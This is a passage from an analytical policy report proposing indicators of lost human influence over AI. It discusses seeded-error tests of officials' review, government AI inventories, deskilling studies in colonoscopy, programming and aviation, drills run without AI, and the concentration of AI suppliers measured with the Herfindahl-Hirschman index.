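With 200 planted errors, the 15% could be off by about five percentage points either way through chance alone. If a small office planted 20 and caught three, the rate would still be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Small offices would have to pool results over several years or with similar offices.

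When the test is run on live cases, the tester has to intercept every planted error that officials miss, so that nobody loses a benefit because of the experiment. The errors also need to resemble the software's real ones, since a pensioner's birth year recorded as 2019 is much easier to notice than a plausible but wrong assessment of someone's capacity to work. Where the law leaves room for judgement, there may be no agreed error to plant, so the randomised recommendations used in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues would work better.

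An ordinary seeded-error test also covers only the files that reach an official. The Justice Department reports using machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. Agents who carefully checked every threat that such software ranked near the top might never see one that it had wrongly ranked at the bottom. A tester could plant a serious threat among the low-ranked ones and record whether, and how quickly, anyone found it. This would test whether the software controls the agents' agenda, which neither the override rate nor the ordinary test can detect.

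### Armies, spies and reluctant agencies

The largest gaps in the registers are in security. OMB does not require the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to file an inventory. According to Wall Street Journal reports that Brookings cites, the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The department would not have to report that use, so the inventories can omit important uses of AI while including minor ones, such as a civilian agency's tool for tagging photographs.

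Civilian agencies can withhold entries too. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department listed 315 AI uses for 2025, 188 of them active, and acknowledged leaving out some information because of legal restrictions. The inventory also omits AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed across agencies.

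Outside verification would be much harder for armies than for benefit offices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts AI with nuclear missiles. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Inspectors would have no comparable way to determine how much of a targeting decision came from software. The paper also describes a US command strategy that uses AI to analyse information with increasing autonomy and speed up commanders' decisions. Commanders may therefore still formally decide but have less and less time to disagree with the AI's analysis.

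Some disclosure is possible without revealing the systems. OMB already requires an agency that waives a safeguard for a secret AI use to publish the number of such uses and the number of safeguards it waived. Armed forces could similarly publish the number of decision types in which AI makes recommendations, and the results of seeded-error tests in exercises, without naming any weapon.

Agencies outside the security field have a different reason to report less. In the US inventory, the "high-impact" label brings extra duties, and it applies only if AI is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for AI that they first presumed to be high-impact but then decided was not. Between 2024 and 2025, 32 uses lost their higher-risk status, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, such as the FBI's threat triage. In more than half of these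 cases, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Several agencies edited their inventories around the April compliance deadline, and some removed the "high-impact" label.

Many of these rulings may be right, but when software ranks threats and an agent chooses from the top of the list, it is hard to tell whether the ranking or the agent's judgment was the principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of the decision-making process. AI's presence in the process would also be the better criterion for an indicator of lost influence, because AI can determine an outcome without being the formal basis for it.

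Agencies can also have a motive to report more uses, since the White House wants them to adopt AI and OMB has welcomed the rising total. An agency could list many harmless uses while playing down the few in which AI makes decisions. Other gaps are due to neglect. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, once told 15 agencies to update incomplete inventories. In Australia, statements on AI use became mandatory for many government bodies in February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information.

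### Applying the four questions

Several governments already collect annual figures, but they count different things: use cases in the United States, tools in Britain and algorithm descriptions in the Netherlands. Sweden's count of decisions would be the best model for an international series, although nobody has repeated it since 2020. Such a series would need few new reporting procedures. On OMB's form, agencies report whether a deployed high-impact use has an appeal process and a fail-safe, but not how many decisions it affected or how many of its outputs officials changed. Adding those two numbers, reported separately for fixed rules, machine learning and agents, would turn a list of systems into a usable indicator.

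The number of systems and their share of decisions are both poor measures of loss of influence. Sweden automated 82% of the decisions in its survey, but people wrote the rules and could change them. Robodebt may have accounted for a small share of Australia's official decisions, yet hundreds of thousands of people had little power to correct it. The seeded-error test comes closest to measuring loss of influence because it shows whether human reviewers catch errors. It should be paired with a record of what happened after officials objected, since Robodebt continued despite their objections.

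Sweden's figure also makes it hard to defend a threshold for the overall share, because any threshold below 82% would have been crossed in 2019, before those agencies used any AI to decide cases. A threshold for detecting errors has a more natural reference point, which is how well officials do without AI. A tester could give one group of officials files with planted errors in the AI's recommendations, and another group the same files with the same errors in a colleague's draft. If officials caught 60% of the colleague's errors and 15% of the AI's, they would be deferring to the AI. A government could then set a minimum without choosing an arbitrary percentage, for example by requiring officials to catch at least as many errors from AI as from a colleague.

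The test could also give a warning early enough to act on. Officials can start to catch fewer errors while they still have their posts, the legal power to refuse, and a working alternative to the software. By the time the share of fully automated decisions rises, those posts may be gone. However, the comparison with a colleague's draft could miss a gradual loss of skill. If officials forget how to assess a case themselves, they will miss more errors in both kinds of draft, and the gap between the two scores could stay the same.

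## Loss of human expertise

Detecting a gradual loss of skill requires first deciding whose abilities to test, then testing what those people can do without AI. Skilled people may get worse at work they used to do well, newcomers may never learn it, and fewer people may enter the profession. These losses can occur separately. For example, a hospital's senior doctors could be as good as ever and still have nobody to replace them in 20 years.

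### Doctors on days without AI

Deskilling is a decline in people's unaided ability after they have relied on a machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals already track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

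*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, it switched itself on for some days and off for others, so the doctors regularly worked without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

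The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the software. That would be a change in attention more than in knowledge, and it might reverse fairly quickly.

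However, a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 procedures in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients may also have been different. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The centre with the highest rate at the start (39.7%) had the largest fall, as would be expected if its earlier rate had been partly luck.

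In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This is also odd, because AI generally raised detection in randomised trials. An extra cause that affected every patient, such as a different mix of people from the waiting list, would explain the pattern well. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a more worrying explanation, which is that if regular use of AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, some of the benefit in those trials may come from comparing doctors using AI with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

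*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only this one study. A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no statistically significant differences. An editorial on a separate study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, likewise called its results a reassuring signal.

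The Norwegian trial weakens the case for deskilling but does not refute it. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with no change or with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial counted only growths of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the software altogether, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it, which may make it harder to stay alert. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which the same doctors work under both conditions.

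The Norwegian data also show how an average can mislead as a measure of changing skill. The rate among the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after its removal, but this does not necessarily mean that they learned from it. Three of them, who had all started with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, this change in who did the work would by itself have raised the group's rate to about 36%. A national indicator of unaided skill would therefore have to follow the same people over time, or at least correct for who is being tested.

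### Programmers who finish the task without learning it

Doctors with 28 years of experience can lose a skill they already have, while someone who starts work with an AI assistant may never acquire it. The second problem is easier to study because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. All the programmers knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

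The programmers with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Those who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. Debugging is also the skill people most need to supervise code written by AI.

The average combines participants who used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI into six groups.

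| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
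| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by size, the groups average about 51%, which implies that the programmers without AI scored around two-thirds. So people who asked for explanations or concepts learned roughly as much as those who had no assistant. The two people in the top group did better, but that is too few to prove much. Those who kept asking AI to find their mistakes spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least.

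The participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may partly reflect who they were. A curious programmer might ask more questions and also score higher on any quiz. Only the overall gap is between randomly assigned groups, and it comes from a quiz taken minutes after a short task, so it doesn't show what happens over a year in a job, where people may return to a library many times. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, because a programmer using one doesn't have to work out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) has since reported that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

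AI does not always hold beginners back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better work. Six doctors are too few to establish much, but there is a plausible explanation for the difference from the programming study. Software that draws a box around a growth shows trainees what to look for and still leaves them to examine and remove it, while an assistant that writes the whole program leaves beginners nothing to practise. An employer who wants to preserve expertise could therefore use AI in training, as long as trainees still do the part they are supposed to learn.

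### Mathematicians who expect to leave

A profession can also shrink because people no longer want to join it or cannot find work in it. Mathematics is an early example, since AI solved a series of famous open problems in 2026. Three mathematics graduate students at MIT, including Dora Woodruff, began surveying their classmates for a letter to the department. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the questionnaire spread beyond MIT and that 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions answered it.

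A survey published at the end of October asked respondents whether they had become more or less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that about 70% said less likely and 9% said more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% thought it would be harder to get a tenured job.

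The survey measured expectations, and only the direction in which they had changed. Someone whose chance of staying had fallen from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as someone whose chance had fallen from 60% to 10%. Respondents chose to take part, and a questionnaire passed between worried colleagues probably reaches more worried people. The survey also covered a short and unusual period. Opinions could settle as departments adapt, or they could get worse, since nearly everyone answered before the largest batch of AI results in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

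Many of these people would have left anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across science and technology subjects, 53% of doctoral graduates leave academia at the end of their doctorate and 30% secure a permanent academic post. That leaves 47 of every 100 graduates competing for 30 permanent posts. If ten of the 47 gave up because of AI, the rest could still fill every post. The number of academic mathematicians depends at least as much on how many posts universities pay for, and AI could reduce that too. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year that a postdoctoral researcher costs with $2,000 of AI use for a professor.

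AI may not be the only reason for the pessimism. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer young researchers in the United States plan academic careers amid changes to funding and international student policy. The mathematicians' survey does point to AI in particular. Over half of the respondents would rather leave than do a job that consisted only of digesting and explaining AI's proofs, according to DeepTech. They most often gave deep understanding and beauty as their reasons for choosing mathematics. Some also said their supervisors answered questions by telling them to ask AI, so the students who stay may learn less from senior mathematicians.

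A survey of expectations is still useful as an early signal, because people usually think about leaving before they leave. It would be most useful if the same team asked the same people every six months and recorded who had left, which would show how well the answers predict behaviour. Universities could add the numbers of doctoral applicants and advertised posts, which change more slowly but are harder to dispute. The survey could also affect what it measures, as Jedlička observed of rumours about a failing bank, because a student who reads that 70% of young mathematicians doubt their future has one more reason to choose another field.

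### When a lost skill is a lost power

People can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues, who propose rules for escalating slow AI harms, give the example of celestial navigation, which most sailors stopped practising once they had GPS. Few captains can now find their position from the stars, but they know where they are more precisely than their predecessors did, and they still choose where to go. The same could be true of a doctor who has become worse at finding growths alone but finds more with software, since patients mainly care about the combined result.

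This argument is sound as long as the tool works and its users can tell when it doesn't. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an opponent could interfere with GPS. Navigation is an easy case because a captain will notice if GPS places the ship on land, but someone who can't read code has no equivalent way to tell that a program will fail next month.

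To keep their influence, people need enough expertise to check AI's work and to replace AI if it fails or they decide to stop using it. Most skills aren't needed for either. Accountants who forget how to do long division can still check a result by comparing cheap calculators from a dozen manufacturers. But if a tax authority's staff forget how to judge whether a company's accounts are plausible, the authority has to accept its software's output.

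In mathematics, checking a result does not always require human experts. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so the computer could confirm the proof before any person understood it. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere then began writing a version that people could read. If the world lost human mathematicians, it could therefore still tell true theorems from false ones, but fewer people could say what the theorems mean, whether the code states the question correctly, or which question to ask next. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that the main challenge is to preserve people's capacity to develop, understand and communicate mathematics, and calls for universities to rely more on talks and oral examinations when they train and hire.

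Few fields outside mathematics have anything like Lean, a program that checks proofs. No program can verify that a judge sentenced fairly or that a ministry chose the right flood defences, so people who accept AI's answers in such fields need enough expertise to disagree with them. An indicator of lost expertise should focus on this kind of work and ignore skills that people can safely give up.

### Timed drills

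An institution's ability to do its essential work without AI is a more relevant measure than any individual's test score. Institutions can test this by switching the AI off for a set time and recording what gets done. Hospitals already rehearse for computer failures by going back to paper records, and a drill without AI would test judgement as well as record-keeping.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day, about 250 of which are urgent because the claimants have no other income. Once a year, its staff work without the AI for a day on 1,000 closed claims whose correct outcomes an expert panel has already settled. They decide 600 correctly in the first year, 400 in the second, and 200 in the third. If the AI were switched off, the staff would need to handle at least the 250 urgent claims each day, while the others could wait. By the third year they could no longer do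 so, and the minister could not have switched off the AI without leaving some of the urgent claimants without money.

The drill measures all three kinds of loss together. Experienced staff may have slowed down, recent recruits may never have learned to decide a claim unaided, or there may be fewer staff. To tell these apart, the office could report results by length of service and per person. If people hired before the AI was introduced still decided claims as well as before while newer colleagues struggled, training would be the obvious remedy. If everyone performed well but only half as many people worked there, the office would need to hire.

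A one-day drill can test what people can do immediately without AI, but not how fast they could recover. A longer drill, of perhaps two weeks, would show whether output rises as people remember old routines. It would also reveal gaps unrelated to skill, such as an outdated manual or a database the office has closed. The drill should start with an actual order to switch off the AI, because an office may discover that nobody on duty has the authority to give the order, or that the contract does not allow it.

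The tester would have to block access to AI, since asking people not to use it is unlikely to be enough. In early trials of the programming study, Shen and Tamkin found that about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter instructions, and the researchers eventually used screen recordings to check. An office could also inflate its results by choosing a quiet day or calling in its best people, so an outside body should pick the date. Goodhart's law would be much less of a problem here, because staff who practise deciding claims without AI are keeping the skill the drill is meant to protect.

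Drills take up working time, and some would be dangerous on live cases. A hospital should not withhold a useful diagnostic tool from real patients to find out how its doctors cope without it. It could use stored scans or a simulator instead, though these are less realistic. Organizations could also gather evidence without a drill by recording how much work they still manage to do when their AI supplier has an outage.

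### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airlines have long experience of this problem. On a typical flight, pilots may fly by hand for only a few minutes and leave the rest to the autopilot. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew pulled it into a stall, did not recognise the stall and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

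The US Federal Aviation Administration warned in 2013 that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often when it was safe. Pilots also return to a simulator, usually every six to twelve months, where an examiner can make the automation fail. Those who fall below a minimum standard must retrain before carrying passengers. Other sectors lack such routine tests and retraining requirements.

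Automation may erode pilots' mental skills more than their manual ones. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, working out the next step of the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who had let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse.

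If the same is true in offices, caseworkers might still remember how to fill in a form but no longer notice that a claim doesn't add up. A drill that only counted completed forms would miss this, so some test claims should contain a contradiction or lack a vital document. Some of aviation's advantages are also hard to copy. Its simulators are realistic, pilots have a strong personal interest in staying competent, and a stall is an unambiguous failure, whereas a caseworker who wrongly rejects a claim may never hear about it.

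### The four questions applied to expertise

Some data on unaided performance already exist. Norway's registry records how often doctors find growths, and other countries could collect the same figure. But once every doctor uses AI for every patient, the registry will measure only the combined performance of doctors and software. Continuing the record of unaided performance would then require arranging examinations without AI. Drills without AI are easier to plan from the start, and a common set of test cases would allow comparisons between countries for skills such as reading scans. Benefit claims would need separate tests because each country has its own law.

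A drill is better evidence of lost influence than a skills test because it shows whether people could keep doing a task after withdrawing AI from it. But an office could pass the drill every year and still not be allowed to stop using AI, for example because its ministry had signed a ten-year contract that made AI compulsory. The mathematicians' survey is even less direct evidence of lost influence, since a shortage of mathematicians would reduce human control over some things, such as the choice of research questions, much more than others.

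The threshold can be based on the institution's own duties, which makes it easier to defend than a percentage of decisions. For the benefits office, the threshold is 250 urgent claims a day. Governments would still argue about which claims are urgent, but they already make similar choices when they plan for strikes and power cuts.

That threshold has to allow time to recover. If the office takes a year to train new caseworkers and is losing the capacity for 200 claims a year, it should start training when the drill result falls to 450 (250 plus the 200 lost during training). It would then have acted in the second year, when the result was 400, instead of the third, when it was too late. The margin needs to be much larger for professions that take longer to learn. Training a research mathematician takes about a decade from the start of university, so by the time a drill detected a shortage,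 the people who could have filled it would already have chosen other careers. For those professions, falling applications and pessimistic survey responses are weak evidence, but they may be the only evidence available early enough to act on.

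## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

Supplier concentration is the degree to which many users depend on the same few AI providers. An office can stop using AI if its staff can still do its urgent work by hand. Otherwise it needs another supplier whenever its own fails, doubles the price or withdraws the service. When concentration is high, thousands of organisations could need a replacement on the same day, with very few suppliers to choose from.

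The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is already trying to monitor this dependence in finance. The G20 group of large economies created it after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders, and its members include central banks, finance ministries and regulators. In October 2025, at the request of South Africa, which held the G20 presidency, the FSB proposed a set of indicators in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*.

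### What the Financial Stability Board proposes to measure

The indicators for AI suppliers cover five areas.

| Area | What authorities need to know | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party relationships | How much AI comes from outside the firm | Share of AI applications that third parties implement; share that use pre-trained models |
| Criticality | Whether a failure would stop essential work | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans |
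| Concentration | How many services depend on the same supplier | Number of critical services that one supplier, or several closely connected ones, support; market shares; exposure to particular countries |
| Substitutability | Whether users could go elsewhere | Relative cost and performance; cost of switching and time to switch; number of competing suppliers |
| Systemic importance | How much of the financial system a failure would affect | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on third-party AI; their share of the sector's assets |

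The Financial Stability Board notes that none of these conditions necessarily creates a systemic risk by itself. If every bank in a country used the same chatbot to write its staff newsletter, the banks would all depend on one supplier, but an outage would hardly matter. The danger arises when many institutions rely on the same supplier for essential work and cannot easily replace it.

One less obvious indicator is the share of ordinary business software that relies on AI. A supplier may add an AI feature in an update to an accounting package that a bank bought years ago. Some large banks now check suppliers' release notes for AI features that nobody at the bank has approved, according to a case study in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Work can therefore pass to AI without the user choosing to hand it over,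 and a survey that asks firms which AI tools they have adopted could miss this.

The 2025 report lists two further indicators under other headings. It puts the number of institutions that use each popular pre-trained model under market correlations, because traders with similar models may all try to sell at once, and the degree of automated decision-making under governance. The number of suppliers and the amount that AI decides are therefore separate measurements, which matters for anyone who wants to use the number of suppliers as evidence of disempowerment.

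### Missing data

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. Many of their surveys of firms were voluntary, so the firms that answered may not have been typical. Authorities also used different definitions of AI, and a few had none.

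Even the share of AI that comes from third parties is hard to compare. Some banks report a model they bought and modified as third-party, while others report it as internal. The recorded share could fall because banks changed their labels while still relying on the same supplier.

Authorities know less about how critical the services are. A few ask banks to rate how critical their own AI uses are, but a bank cannot see how many others rely on the same supplier. Authorities generally don't survey the AI suppliers, many of which fall outside financial regulation. A bank may know whose model it uses but not which cloud company runs it. It may also have no contract with the developers of a free model or software library, so it would have little recourse if a serious fault appeared.

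The largest gap is in assessing how easily AI services can be replaced. The Board found little evidence that authorities examine this in depth. It suggests comparing the prices and test scores of popular models as a readily available measure, but a bank may still need months to switch between models with equal scores because it has to test the new one before using it.

### What it asks authorities and banks to do

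The Financial Stability Board encourages national authorities to turn its indicators into agreed metrics, talk to AI companies as well as banks, and share data with other regulators in the same country. It also says that it and the international bodies that set financial standards should work towards common definitions and fill the remaining gaps. These recommendations are not binding, and the report does not specify an indicator value at which an authority should act.

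The Financial Stability Board's later work has concentrated more on what firms should do. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about advanced AI in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), which also described markets as vulnerable to a disorderly correction. Bailey asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through technology they share, according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (2026).

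On 15 October the Financial Stability Board published the final version of 12 recommended practices for financial firms. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary and cover dependence on outside AI suppliers, and that the Board's report also lists workforce deskilling among the risks. The June consultation draft describes firms that record their exposure to AI suppliers, arrange for their data to be portable, and plan an exit for high-risk uses, either to another supplier or to manual work. The Board also suggests asking suppliers how they have tested their ability to cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy.

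These plans could all be sensible and still fail together. Suppose 70 banks rely on one supplier and each names the same competitor as its backup. The competitor may have enough computing power to take any one of them, but not all 70. Only an authority that collects the plans would notice the problem. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that safe AI adoption will remain on the Board's agenda in 2027. Collecting these plans would be a useful next step.

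### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual summary of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ to sₙ are the shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred suppliers with 1% each score 100. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight, so a market in which one company has 70% scores much higher than one in which three companies share the same 70%.

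Four suppliers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market give

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Now suppose the first two companies resell the same underlying model under different names. A fault in that model would affect 70% of the market, so the true figure is

70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. The market has the equivalent of fewer than two suppliers, although it appears to have 3.3. Counting copies of one AI model as separate company board members creates the same problem.

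Companies often resell other companies' AI models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. An authority therefore has to identify which model a product uses, as well as which company sells it. The Financial Stability Board partly accounts for this by counting "closely connected" suppliers together.

US merger guidelines published in 2023 class a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, and treat a merger as presumptively harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. In the example, the shared model adds 2,400 points without any merger, so competition authorities might never review the increase.

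The suppliers' nationality can matter as much as their ownership. If the suppliers with 40%, 30% and 20% are American and the one with 10% is French, the index calculated by country is 90² + 10² = 8,200. A customer elsewhere could choose among four companies but would depend on the laws and foreign policy of only two countries.

### Concentration in models, cloud and chips

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a combined 88% share of the market for paid programming interfaces to language models, which implies a concentration index of at least about 2,580. This minimum assumes that the three have equal shares, and any other split would raise the index. The 88% figure leaves out companies that run a free model on their own computers.

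British financial firms appear to use a wider range of models. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most-used model suppliers made up 44% of supplier mentions in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Over the same period, the share of AI uses implemented by third parties rose from 17% to 33%. The Financial Stability Board ranks these surveys among the richest public sources on the subject, but firms named suppliers without saying how much they used each one, so a bank's main model could count the same as one in a small pilot.

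The British figure is also not enough to calculate the market's index. If the top three suppliers split the 44% equally and many tiny ones shared the rest, the index would be about 650. If one supplier had nearly all of the 44%, the index could be over 1,900. Authorities would need to publish every supplier's share, or at least the index itself, for a proper comparison.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025. These shares add 1,410 points to the index, and smaller rivals add few. Among British financial firms, the top three providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use, which implies an index of at least roughly 1,800. A global average can therefore understate how much one sector depends on the same companies. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud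 vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are under pressure to use more cloud suppliers.

Chips are the most concentrated part of the supply chain, according to the Financial Stability Board. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's designs making up much of the rest. Nvidia's share alone would add at least 3,600 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of chip designers. But all three companies rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC, which makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. The index would fall if Google gained customers from Nvidia, even though dependence on TSMC would stay the same.

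The computers are also concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which gives a concentration index by country of at least 5,850. Their dataset covered only a small part of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, most countries clearly have to rent AI computing power from abroad or go without.

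Two trends could change these figures. Large technology companies increasingly sell chips, cloud services and models together, which can be cheaper and faster for customers but makes it harder to replace one part. Free models that users can download reduce dependence on suppliers. For example, a bank that stores one on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer closes. According to the Financial Stability Board, six of the 25 highest-ranked models on one public leaderboard had open licences in July 2025, although firms still used proprietary models more widely.

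### Time to switch

The index measures how customers are spread among suppliers at one moment, but not what would happen if one of them disappeared.

In a hypothetical example, two markets each have 100 equal-sized banks, and each bank uses one AI supplier. In the first market, three suppliers serve 70, 20 and 10 banks, which gives a concentration index of 5,400, and any bank can switch suppliers in a day. In the second, five suppliers serve 20 banks each, which gives an index of 2,000, but switching takes 180 days. If the largest supplier in the first market fails, the banks lose a total of 70 days of service (70 banks for one day each). If any supplier in the second market fails, they lose 3,600 days (20 banks for 180 days each). The second market loses about 50 times as much service, even though its lower index makes it look much safer.

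The one-day estimate may be too optimistic. The two surviving suppliers in the first market served 30 banks between them and would suddenly need to serve 100. A bank that tested its switch alone would not know how long switching takes when 69 other banks are moving too. Share and switching time therefore affect each other, so an authority should measure how long switching takes when a supplier fails for all its customers at once.

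Technical work is only part of the delay in switching models. A bank has to rewrite instructions it tuned to the old model, check the new model's errors, train its staff and agree a contract. Switching may take more work if the bank uses AI agents, because these connect to many other business systems. Keeping a second supplier ready shortens the delay but costs money, and the Financial Stability Board warns that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

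OpenAI's withdrawal from China shows that customers can lose an AI supplier for political as well as technical reasons. In June 2024, OpenAI gave developers there about two weeks' notice that it would block access to its programming interface from 9 July. Chinese competitors such as Alibaba and Baidu quickly offered to help these customers switch to their services. Customers in a country without its own AI companies would have had fewer options.

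A shorter loss occurred on 11 December 2024, when ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its video generator Sora were down for over four hours. According to OpenAI, a new monitoring tool had overloaded the system that manages the company's servers. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but removing the tool required access to the same overloaded system, so they could not immediately undo the change. The outage was caused by an ordinary software fault, not by an AI resisting its owners, and it affected every customer at once.

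Such outages have measurable effects outside the supplier. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and the volume of share trading, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests some investors were already relying on ChatGPT and did not replace it at once. It is weaker evidence that they could not trade without it, since many may have waited a few hours.

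Failures can also start lower in the supply chain. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted both Lloyds, a British bank, and Perplexity, an AI search company. A firm that used different companies for its AI and its data storage could still lose both at once if both suppliers ran on the same cloud.

### Europe's list of critical providers

The European Union has gone further than monitoring by letting financial regulators directly oversee technology companies that the financial sector depends on. They can do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities, published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

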